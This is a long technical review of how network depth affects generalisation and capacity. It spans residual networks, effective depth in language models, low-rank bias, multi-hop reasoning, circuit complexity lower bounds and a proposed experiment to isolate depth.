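On some tasks, depth makes little difference when the number of weights is fixed. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) divided 100,000 weights among one, two, four, eight or ten layers. On graphs with 50 or 100 nodes, training loss and test accuracy were about the same at every depth. The shallow models ran much faster, because a graphics processor can compute a whole layer at once but has to compute the layers in order.

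The largest gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In 2025, Kevin Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals using networks of up to 1,024 layers, where most earlier work had used two to five. The deeper networks did far better on many tasks. But the robots kept producing new data as they explored, so this result does not show how added depth affects a network that has already fitted a fixed training set.

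Language models can also repeat layers. In *Loopback Transformer*, Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared such models with standard ones that had the same number of computing steps and were trained on the same amount of text. The models with repeated layers stored 40% to 75% as many weights, not counting those for the vocabulary, and predicted text slightly better at every size tested. At the three smaller sizes, their prediction error was 0.005 to 0.039 nats lower.

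Ouyang and colleagues got this gain by changing how the model combines the results of successive passes. A simpler model that only repeated the same layers did worse than the standard model at two of those three sizes and about equally well at the third. With this much text, having fewer distinct layers therefore gives a smaller and less certain advantage than it did with 1,000 Sudoku puzzles.

Running a trained model for more passes than it used in training can make its predictions worse, even though this adds no weights and involves no further fitting. When a small model went from four passes to eight, its error rose by 0.06 nats with the new design and by 0.45 nats with simple repetition.

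### Does the amount of data explain the difference?

The amount of training data partly explains when added depth hurts. Peleg and Hein found that it hurt with a few dozen images, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that four layers did worse than two with 1,000 puzzles. The cases where depth clearly helped mostly involved a great deal of data or a steady supply of new data. Jolicoeur-Martineau also thinks the smaller network probably did better because there was too little data. *One Step Forward and K Steps Back*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, supports this view. It describes a looped model trained to repair partly scrambled answers. The model beat the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, and kept improving as the researchers made it larger and gave it more data.

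However, several results do not fit this explanation. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the extra layer harmed trained networks about as much with 600 images as with 30. For random networks, it helped slightly with 30 images and hurt with 600, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Nichani and colleagues saw test loss rise with depth for both 5,000 and 25,000 images. Alexander and colleagues found that depth helped random networks with only 15 measurements, because the preference it created suited the task.

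The language models had far more data than the image networks, but they also stopped well short of a perfect fit, and either difference could explain why depth helped them. A better test would vary depth and the number of examples, keep the number of weights fixed, and train every network to a perfect fit. Nichani and colleagues varied depth widely but let the number of weights grow with it, while Pakman and colleagues added only one layer, with the number of weights almost constant.

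## Do trained deep networks use their depth?

A depth limit matters only if training would otherwise use the extra layers. If a 100-layer network learns something that ten layers could compute, limiting it to 20 layers changes little. If it learns long computations for tasks that need them, the limit may rule some of them out.

The extra layers of a trained network could be idle, so that removing them wouldn't change the output. They could refine an answer that earlier layers formed, and removing them would make the output somewhat worse. Or they could carry out new steps that build on earlier results, and removing them would ruin the tasks that need those steps. Researchers often report an "effective depth", the number of layers that matter by some measure, but some measures can't distinguish these cases.

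### Short paths through residual networks

Early evidence that deep networks can behave like shallower ones came from residual networks, where data can pass either through a block of layers or around it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) treated a 110-layer image network as a collection of paths. Each path goes either through or around each of the network's 54 blocks, so there are 2^54 paths.

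In one experiment, deleting almost any single block from a trained residual network, without retraining it, made no noticeable difference to its error on CIFAR-10. In VGG, an older design with no connections that skip layers, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. But deleting ten blocks from the residual network raised its error from about 6% to around 20%. The blocks' functions therefore overlap a great deal, but the blocks still contribute to the network's accuracy.

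Veit and his colleagues also measured the gradient, the signal gradient descent uses to adjust the weights, along paths of different lengths. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active at each step, so that it learned mostly from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. This method still trains all 54 blocks over time, so the result does not show that a network with only 23 blocks would do as well.

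*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested that more directly by placing blocks side by side instead of in sequence. A 14-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer networks had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. All three had 1.7 million weights. An eight-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. Most of the 110 sequential steps were therefore unnecessary for this task, but eight were too few.

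### Where the classes separate

In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) defined effective depth for image networks without such bypasses. At each layer, they averaged the layer's outputs over the training images in each class, then assigned every training image to the class with the nearest average. The effective depth is the first layer where this rule makes almost no mistakes, because the rule could then replace all the layers above.

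On CIFAR-10, networks with eight or more hidden layers all had an effective depth of about seven. Adding layers beyond that still made the classes more tightly clustered, so the extra layers seem to have refined a classification that the earlier layers had already made.

The effective depth of a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits was five with correct labels and ten when 2% of the labels were random. This is consistent with the idea that memorising noise takes more layers than learning the pattern. But a five-layer limit would not necessarily prevent memorising, because even a two-layer network can fit any training labels if it is wide enough.

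Galanti and his colleagues used the difference to bound the error on new data. Suppose corrupting a given share of the labels in half of the data raises the depth needed to separate the classes above a network's effective depth. Then the network's error on new data should be below roughly that share, provided its mistakes are spread evenly at random. For the digits, the bound was 10% and the actual error was 0.75%. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 66% and the actual error was 27%.

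### Low rank is not a short description

Other work measures the rank of what a network computes. A layer without ReLUs multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of weights. The matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in the input that affect the output, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches each one. Stacking layers makes the singular values more unequal. If each layer preserves one direction and shrinks another to 80% of its size, 20 layers shrink the second to about 1%.

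*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect in the outputs of the last hidden layer. The study compared these outputs for every pair of 256 inputs and calculated the "effective rank" of the resulting table of similarities. Effective rank is highest when all the singular values are equal and lowest when one dominates. In thousands of networks with random weights, effective rank tended to fall as depth increased. The difference remained after networks of each depth had fitted their training data perfectly. In networks without ReLUs, it also appeared when random search replaced gradient descent, so the architecture itself seems to cause it.

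The bias helped only up to a point. In one test of networks with 1 to 16 layers, those with four or eight layers predicted best. Very deep networks also failed to fit some high-rank linear functions that shallow ones fitted perfectly.

Low rank is a different kind of simplicity from a short description. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has the highest possible rank, but a circuit needs no gates to compute it. A 32-by-32 matrix of rank one can take 63 arbitrary numbers to describe. Huh and colleagues claim only that the network's internal representations become simpler, not that the function it computes does.

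The bottleneck rank extends the idea to nonlinear functions. It is the smallest number k for which one ReLU network can reduce the input to k numbers and another can compute the output from them. A function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most one, because the first network can compute the answer itself. A lookup table for yes-or-no questions therefore has no higher a bottleneck rank than a short rule, so a preference for low bottleneck rank does not protect against memorising such answers.

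Jacot introduced this measure in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022), which shows that infinitely deep networks with a penalty on large weights favour low-rank functions. Most layers only pass the k numbers along, and each number increases the weights needed in every layer. A residual network can pass numbers along without any weights, so one might expect it not to have this bias.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, proved that it can survive. Residual networks also have a matrix at the input and another at the output, and the penalty covers these too. It can be cheaper to keep both small and let the layers between them amplify the signal, but amplification has a cost for each independent direction. For an infinitely deep residual network without ReLUs, whose blocks each contain two weight matrices, a singular value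 σ adds this much to the total penalty:

- σ, if σ is at most λ
- λ(1 + ln(σ/λ)), if σ is larger than λ

λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty weighs on the residual blocks relative to the input and output matrices. When λ is large, the total is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). As λ approaches zero, the total becomes nearly proportional to the rank (the number of singular values above zero). A matrix with one singular value of 8 and a matrix with two of 4 have the same nuclear norm, but with λ = 0.001 the total for the second is nearly 1.9 times the total for the first.

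With ReLUs and a very small λ, the bottleneck rank sets an upper limit on the cost in the same way. These results describe the weights that minimize this cost for each function, and gradient descent may not find those weights.

More recent work suggests that the low-rank bias can do harm. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved that depth favours low rank in a simplified linear model even without a penalty on weights. For example, if a ten-class network multiplies five matrices of equal total size, its output is about 20 times as large when each matrix has two equal singular values as when each has nine. Larger outputs make the network more confident and lower its training loss, although the outputs for different classes point in less distinct directions. Among 45 networks trained on handwritten digits, those with lower rank generally predicted worse,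 and greater width raised the rank.

### What language models do with their later layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a list of numbers kept for each token (a word or word fragment). Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B while it processed school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers or on the predictions for later tokens, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half did.

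They also converted the values at intermediate layers into predictions. From about the middle of the model onward, the five most likely tokens increasingly matched those in the final output. The second half therefore mostly refines the prediction and produces little that later computation uses.

Studies that remove layers fit this picture, except on maths. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Andrey Gromov and others, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but with damage to its performance in maths. Other researchers found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping neighbouring ones, except at the very beginning and end, but these changes also hurt performance in maths.

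If removing layers makes a model worse at maths, those layers may have been carrying out new steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for such steps in maths problems and in questions that require chaining several facts, but found that computation did not shift towards later layers as difficulty increased. They also tried to predict the activations of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights from those of a shallower Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers.

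*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights effectively used about the same share of their layers. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use a larger share either. Their advantage seems to come from writing more steps and reading them back, so limiting their layers would not limit the total number of steps they can take.

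Refining a prediction can still change it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers tend to favour common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. When a fact took several tokens to state, the first token needed more layers than the rest.

Language models can benefit from having many layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 200 data points from an earlier set of language models and separated the effects of width, depth and data on prediction error. The part of the error due to limited depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth, so doubling the layers would about halve that part. In the paper's formula, increasing width reduces a different part of the error, so it cannot fully make up for missing layers.

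Liu and colleagues explain this as averaging, in which many layers make similar corrections with independent errors that partly cancel. In a small language model, most middle layers changed the running numbers by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens, and the changes made by neighbouring layers had little in common. Small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network showed the same pattern when the larger network's layers were unrelated to each other. Liu and colleagues accept that groups of layers may do different jobs, with averaging inside each group. A follow-up, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), traces the averaging to attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens.

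On this account, limiting depth reduces accuracy even if the extra layers add no new kind of computation. But accuracy drops because the model fits text in general less well, so the drop is weak evidence about overfitting.

### Tasks that need more steps

Models do fail at some tasks when they have too few layers. To name the birthplace of a film's director, a model must first identify the director, so the question takes two "hops". The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) explains that each layer allows one round of communication between tokens, so a question with k hops usually needs at least k layers. It also cites experiments in which extra width did not make up for too few layers. The appendix to *AgentVidBench* (2026) restates a theorem that, for any transformer of fixed size, there is some long enough chain that it cannot solve in a single pass. The theorem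 covers worst cases and assumes that the model's pattern of attention does not depend on the question.

Some chains need fewer rounds than they have hops. A father's mother is a grandmother whoever the people are, so a model could combine eight family relations in pairs and finish in three rounds, the same way the tree of XOR gates computes parity.

Other evidence suggests that trained models take such steps in order. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues in which language models resolved the first hop in lower layers and the second in higher ones. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* with short stories that link two people through 2 to 10 family relations. In some of the larger models, plausible answers emerged several layers earlier for the easier stories than for the harder ones, but most smaller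 models showed little difference.

The effect was clearer after further training on the stories. The models then used more layers to combine information from longer chains. Curth and colleagues suspect some earlier work missed the effect because its tasks were less controlled and its measurements were averaged over many tokens. Csordás and colleagues also found that later steps used more layers in small models they trained from scratch on maths.

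But using more layers did not make the models generalise better. The models in which all the weights had changed used the most depth, but they did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in their training data. Models in which only the attention weights had been slightly adjusted kept their accuracy on these chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers on the training examples has none left for longer ones.

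Training may also replace a shallow solution with a deeper one. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise all the examples and learn to answer new ones only much later, a pattern called grokking. One proposed explanation is that the network gradually combines shallow circuits into a deeper, more general one, and weight decay then removes the memorised answers because storing them takes extra weight. *Turbo Connection* describes a similar change in multi-hop tasks, where long training strengthens the intermediate answers in the middle layers and later layers come to rely on them.

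Sceptics object that removing a shallow circuit while the network still depends on it would raise the training error, so gradient descent might get stuck. One reply is that a large network can contain both circuits and output a mixture,

a × (shallow answer) + (1 − a) × (deep answer),

with a falling gradually from 1 to 0. If both circuits fit the training examples, so does every mixture. But this explains only how the network switches to the deep circuit, and leaves open how that circuit formed.

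Grokking does not always require extra depth either. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues traced how a one-layer transformer switched from memorising to a general method for adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The multi-hop tasks are better evidence that depth matters, because the second hop needs the result of the first. If a depth limit prevents that second step, a model that answers in a single pass may have to memorise the answers.

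## Why the capacity arguments are hard to test

Experiments on depth give conflicting results partly because adding layers to an ordinary network always changes something else too. Poor training, a bad measure of complexity or an unsuitable task can also produce results that look like effects of depth.

### Depth never changes alone

Each layer of a plain network, apart from the input and output layers, has about width × width weights. If an engineer compares an eight-layer network of width 512 with a 16-layer network, the deeper one can have the same width or the same number of weights, but not both.

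| Layers | Width | Weights | Weights × layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 2.10 million | 16.8 million |
| 16 | 512 | 4.19 million | 67.1 million |
| 16 | 362 | 2.10 million | 33.5 million |
| 16 | 256 | 1.05 million | 16.8 million |

The last column is a rough guide to capacity, following the VC bounds for ReLU networks.

Doubling the depth while keeping the width at 512 shows what happens when someone adds layers to an existing network. But it also doubles the number of weights and roughly quadruples the capacity, so any harm could come from size rather than depth. Narrowing the deeper network to 362 shows how best to shape a network with a fixed number of weights. But extra width usually helped in the image experiments, so a worse result could come from the lost width. Narrowing it to 256 keeps the capacity roughly constant and tests whether depth matters apart from its effect on capacity,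 but leaves the deeper network with half the weights.

Training networks at many widths and depths does not fully separate the effects of width, depth and number of weights. Width and depth together determine the number of weights, so researchers can separate the three effects only by assuming a formula for how they combine. Looped networks don't help either, because their extra steps reuse existing layers and so don't test the effect of adding new ones.

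### When poor training looks like overfitting

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The deeper network made more errors on both the training images and new images. The errors on new images alone would fit the usual worry about capacity, but a network that overfits should do well on its training images.

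Lack of capacity could not explain the 56-layer network's higher training error either. Twenty of its layers could have computed the same function as the 20-layer network, and the other 36 could have passed the values along unchanged. Some set of weights would therefore have fit the training data at least as well as the 20-layer network did, but gradient descent did not find one. Kaiming He and his colleagues introduced residual networks to solve this problem. A residual block passes its input along unchanged if its weights are all zero.

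A low training error does not rule out a training problem. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" describes a residual network with 1,202 layers that misclassified fewer than 0.1% of the training images. Its error on new images was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best 110-layer network. Kaiming He and his colleagues suggested that the larger network had overfitted, since it had 19.4 million weights and the 110-layer network had 1.7 million.

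Their next paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), makes that explanation less certain. They rearranged the operations in each block so that nothing altered the values on the path that bypasses it. With the old arrangement, a 1,001-layer network had an error of 7.61% on new images, compared with 5.93% for a 164-layer one. The new arrangement reduced these errors to 4.92% and 5.46%, so the deeper network now did better. The change barely affected the number of weights, so capacity alone could not explain the deeper network's earlier disadvantage.

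Peleg and Hein found a similar gap between what a network can do and what training finds. When they trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and predicted new images well. Weights that generalise well therefore existed even for that small network, but gradient descent did not find them with only a few dozen images.

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and an experiment that uses one rate at every depth favours whichever depth that rate suits. In a residual network, every block adds to a running total. If the blocks' contributions are unrelated, as they are at the start of training, the total typically grows with the square root of the number of blocks, so it is four times as large in a 64-block network as in a four-block one. If training pushes all the blocks in the same direction, the combined change can be 16 times as large. A learning rate that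 suits four blocks may therefore be far too high for 64.

In 2023, Blake Bordelon and colleagues, and separately Greg Yang and colleagues, divided each block's contribution in a residual network by the square root of the number of blocks. The best learning rate for a shallow network was then close to the best for a deep one.

For transformers, Nolan Dey and colleagues found in 2025 that dividing by the number of blocks itself worked better. Under some other rules, the best learning rate changed with depth, while under others it stayed the same but the layers could learn "lazily", changing so little that the network made poor use of its depth. With the new rule, models with a wider range of width-to-depth ratios used computation efficiently. The best depth in an experiment may therefore depend partly on the training settings, even if the researchers tuned the learning rate.

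### Bounds that allow almost any result

The capacity theorems are hard to test because they rarely yield a prediction that an experiment could contradict. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the bounds are vacuous for modern networks, meaning that they allow any error rate.

For the plain networks in the table, the upper bound on the VC dimension, ignoring constants, is about 350 million with eight layers and 1.5 billion with 16 layers of the same width. With 50,000 training images, the theorem guarantees nothing about either network. The deeper one could predict better or worse than the shallower one without contradicting the theorem, and the theorem would not explain a worse result.

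A vacuous bound could still be useful if it correctly ranked networks by how well they generalise. Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two datasets of small images, varying seven settings that included depth, width and learning rate, and stopped training each network at the same low training loss. They then checked whether networks with higher values on each of more than 40 complexity measures had larger generalisation gaps. They also compared networks that differed in only one setting, because a measure could otherwise do well just by tracking the learning rate.

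Networks with more weights tended to have smaller gaps, as did networks that scored higher on a measure based on the VC dimension. When two networks differed only in depth, the deeper one had the smaller gap in more than nine cases out of ten. A simple capacity argument predicts the opposite of both results. The depth result also differs from that of Nichani and colleagues, but their deepest networks had many more layers, so the two studies might have covered different parts of the same U-shaped curve.

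Several measures based on the size of the weights also failed. The most successful measures were based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) objects that averages can hide failures. Suppose a measure ranks networks correctly when any of six settings changes but always gets the effect of depth wrong. If all seven settings count equally, its average success rate is 86%, yet it is useless for choosing a depth. A correct explanation should hold whichever setting changes, so Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its worst case. Every measure did no better than a coin toss in at least one situation.

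Later work has not produced a reliable replacement. In a 2020 competition, entrants tried to predict generalisation gaps from trained networks and their training data. The winning entry measured how cleanly a network's internal outputs separated the classes and how well its predictions held up on blended training images, rather than using a capacity bound. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness often reflected training settings such as the learning rate and predicted generalisation poorly. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis showed in 2025 that small changes to the training procedure could reverse the trend in some widely used measures while barely affecting the network's predictions.

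Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for models with far more capacity than data, no bound on error for new examples that is calculated only from the training data and the resulting function can be accurate for every learning method and every source of data. Tests of depth therefore cannot rely on a complexity measure that assumes nothing about the method or the data, and are safer if they report the error on new examples directly.

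### Simplicity without an exact measure

A preference for short programs is even harder to test, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short loop could run it on one string after another and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. The loop and the program together might take 10,000 bits. The string would then have a 10,000-bit description, which contradicts its calculated complexity of more than a million bits.

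Researchers can show that a string is simple by finding a short program that produces it, but they have no general way to show that a string is complex. They therefore use substitutes, such as the Lempel-Ziv method that Valle Pérez and his colleagues applied to the outputs of small networks. That method would rate a long table of the binary digits of π as complex because it would find almost no repeated chunks, although a short program can produce the whole table. Its results would also change if the inputs were listed in another order, much as the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

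For this reason, an experiment can show that networks prefer functions that a particular method compresses well, which is weaker than showing that they prefer functions with short programs or small circuits. Agreement between several substitutes helps, but the substitutes may all miss the same hidden patterns.

For very small inputs, researchers can find a function's minimum depth directly instead of using a substitute. There are only 65,536 functions of four bits, so a computer can find the minimum depth of each by listing the functions that one level of gates can compute, then two levels, and so on. But four bits have only 16 patterns, too few examples for a useful test of generalisation.

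### The dispute over random networks

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation by comparing trained networks with networks whose weights were drawn at random and happened to fit the same training images. They concluded that the architecture explains most of a network's ability to generalise and that gradient descent has only a secondary effect. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion, because two technical choices had affected the earlier result.

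One factor was the choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, which gave the networks very large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero, so the gradients are tiny and training almost stops. Some images may then be barely on the right side of the boundary between classes.

Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 trained networks and 2,000 random ones that fit 16 images of zeros and sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the random ones 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which adjusts the weights to the size of each layer, the trained networks averaged 96.3%, while the random ones did about as well as before. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number changes the size of these ReLU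 networks' outputs, but not which class scores higher.

The other choice was how to compare losses. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, enlarging its weights can make its loss as small as desired without changing its answers. Researchers therefore have to adjust for the size of the weights before comparing losses. Chiang and colleagues measured the total size of the weights in each layer, multiplied these measures together, and divided the network's output by the product. Among networks with similar adjusted losses, they found that wider random networks were more accurate.

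However, this divisor can depend on width even when the function does not. For example, a layer that passes 100 values unchanged has a size of 10 by this measure, and one that passes 400 has a size of 20. Over five layers, the divisors are 100,000 and 3.2 million, although neither network changes its input.

Peleg and Hein divided instead by the output's steepest response to a small change in any training or test image. Among networks with similar losses on this scale, the wider random networks were less accurate, reversing the earlier finding. They considered their scale more accurate but based their main conclusions on plain accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

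The trained networks' rise from 83.6% to 96.3% is strong evidence that the original comparison understated the performance of gradient descent. But this evidence comes from tiny training sets, and the method cannot handle much larger ones. At a billion draws per second, picking functions at random would take about four seconds to fit 32 images and almost 600 years to fit 64. Real networks favour some functions over others, which changes these figures, but Peleg and Hein also report that the computation required grows exponentially.

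Other methods avoid this computation by changing the network. Pakman and colleagues handled 600 images by allowing each weight only two values. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that assumes infinite width, which Peleg and Hein consider unsuitable for practical networks. For ordinary networks with thousands of training images, nobody can directly check what random weights that fit the data would predict.

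### Nobody knows how deep natural tasks are

A depth limit does most harm when it is below the depth a task needs. Showing that a task needs ten levels requires a proof that no nine-level circuit of reasonable size can do it. Failing to train a nine-layer network does not prove this, because better weights might exist. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the same difficulty in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A proof that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly would have to rule out every possible setting of a neural network's weights, as well as all other efficient algorithms.

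The best known circuit for a task gives only an upper limit on what the task requires. For about 60 years, the fastest known way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, took a number of operations proportional to N·log N for N values. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the true number is close to N·√(log N), counting gates that only add and scale values. This result settles the size of the circuit for one natural task, but not its depth.

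Researchers can sometimes prove that small, shallow circuits of AND and OR gates cannot solve a practical task. *Structural Complexity of One-Factor Sparse Portfolio Selection* (2026) shows that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth cannot solve a problem of choosing a small set of investments. The proof relies on the classical result that such circuits cannot compute parity. But a two-level circuit of threshold gates can compute parity, so the argument does not show that the task needs a deep neural network.

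The corresponding question for threshold gates is whether TC0 equals NC1. TC0 is the class of functions that polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute with a fixed number of levels, however long the input. NC1, which contains TC0, allows only gates with two inputs but lets the number of levels grow with the logarithm of the input length. Theorists often model a transformer with a fixed number of layers as a TC0 circuit, so the answer would show whether some tasks require more layers as their inputs get longer.

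One candidate task is to work out the final order of five cards after a long list of shuffles. A circuit can combine the shuffles in pairs, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds. Nobody has proved that a fixed number of threshold levels would need too many gates. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) names problems of this type as candidates for separating constant from logarithmic depth, and describes the separation as widely believed but unproven. If the two classes were equal, some fixed number of layers would be enough for each of these tasks, though perhaps with many more gates.

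### Why the proofs are missing

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found an obstacle to many possible proofs that a function has no small circuit. Such a proof can work by finding a property of the function's truth table that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called the proof natural if a large share of all functions have the property and a computer can check for it in time polynomial in the length of the table. The proofs about parity are natural. The property they use is roughly that the output still varies no matter how someone fixes most of the inputs, which is true of almost every random function.

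Such a property can also be used to test for randomness. A computer could check a truth table for the property, which random tables often have but those of functions with small circuits never do. Yet cryptographers have designed functions with small circuits that no efficient test should be able to distinguish from random ones, if problems such as factoring are hard enough. If these designs are secure, no natural proof can work against a class of circuits that can compute these functions.

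This obstacle already applies to TC0, because Naor and Reingold's pseudorandom functions need only five layers of majority gates. Such functions make shallow threshold circuits hard to learn, and they also make it hard to prove what those circuits cannot compute. Natural proofs still work for constant-depth AND and OR circuits, which are too weak to compute functions that look this random.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed what seems possible in November 2026, when each proved that VP differs from VNP. This answers a counterpart of the P versus NP question for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, which is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and column of a square table.

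Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, suggests that the proofs avoid the natural-proofs obstacle because they end with diagonalisation. Such a proof constructs a function that differs from every function in a given class, so it does not need a property that most functions share. But Computational Complexity notes that circuits for adding and multiplying could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the result provides no technique for separating the usual classes.

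The other result does concern ordinary circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication also contained a new lower bound on the number of gates needed to check whether all n items in a list are different. The number must grow faster than n, by a factor of some power of log n. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to n. OpenAI's proof uses networks of tensors, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a computer-checked translation from ordinary circuits to those networks.

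Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1. Separating them would require proving that some function in NC1 needs more than polynomial size at every fixed depth, and a bound slightly above n is far below that. It isn't safe to rely on common belief instead of a proof either. Many researchers had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026, and Aaronson briefly became slightly less confident that P differs from NP.

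### A test that would isolate depth

Artificial tasks avoid the problem of unknown depth because researchers can choose functions whose minimum depth they can prove. If each gate reads two values, a circuit with D levels can depend on at most 2^D inputs, so a function that depends on all of its 64 inputs needs at least six levels. A six-level tree of two-input gates over 64 inputs computes such a function if no gate ignores an input, so the function's minimum depth is exactly six. Researchers could generate many such trees at random, using mostly AND and OR gates, since gradient descent struggles with parity.

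The lower limit also applies only if each unit in the networks takes just two inputs from the layer below. An ordinary unit takes inputs from the whole layer, so a network of ordinary units might need fewer layers. The function that Parkinson and colleagues used to separate two-layer from three-layer networks could be used to test ordinary networks.

Researchers could then train networks with 6, 12 and 24 layers on the same tasks. They would compare the depths at equal width, at equal numbers of weights, and at equal products of weights and layers. They would tune the learning rate separately for each network, train it until it fitted every example, and record any failures. Three depths, three matching rules, five training-set sizes, seven learning rates and ten repeats come to 3,150 runs per task, which is feasible for small networks.

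If capacity causes the harm, error on new data should rise with depth when networks have equal width. The rise should shrink or disappear when the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers is held equal instead. If deep networks tend to learn functions like these trees, their error should stay level or fall as depth increases. Flipping 10% of the training labels in some runs would show whether extra depth increases error more when there are wrong labels to memorise.

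Two further comparisons could separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training method. Researchers could start 12-layer and 24-layer networks from a trained six-layer solution, with the extra layers passing its output along unchanged. If these networks keep predicting well but those with ordinary starting weights do not, the deep architecture can represent a good solution that training from scratch does not find. Researchers could also draw random networks of each depth until some fit the training data. If the predictions of those networks also get worse with depth, gradient descent cannot be the only cause. Because guessing takes so much computation, this comparison would have to use training sets of about 30 examples.
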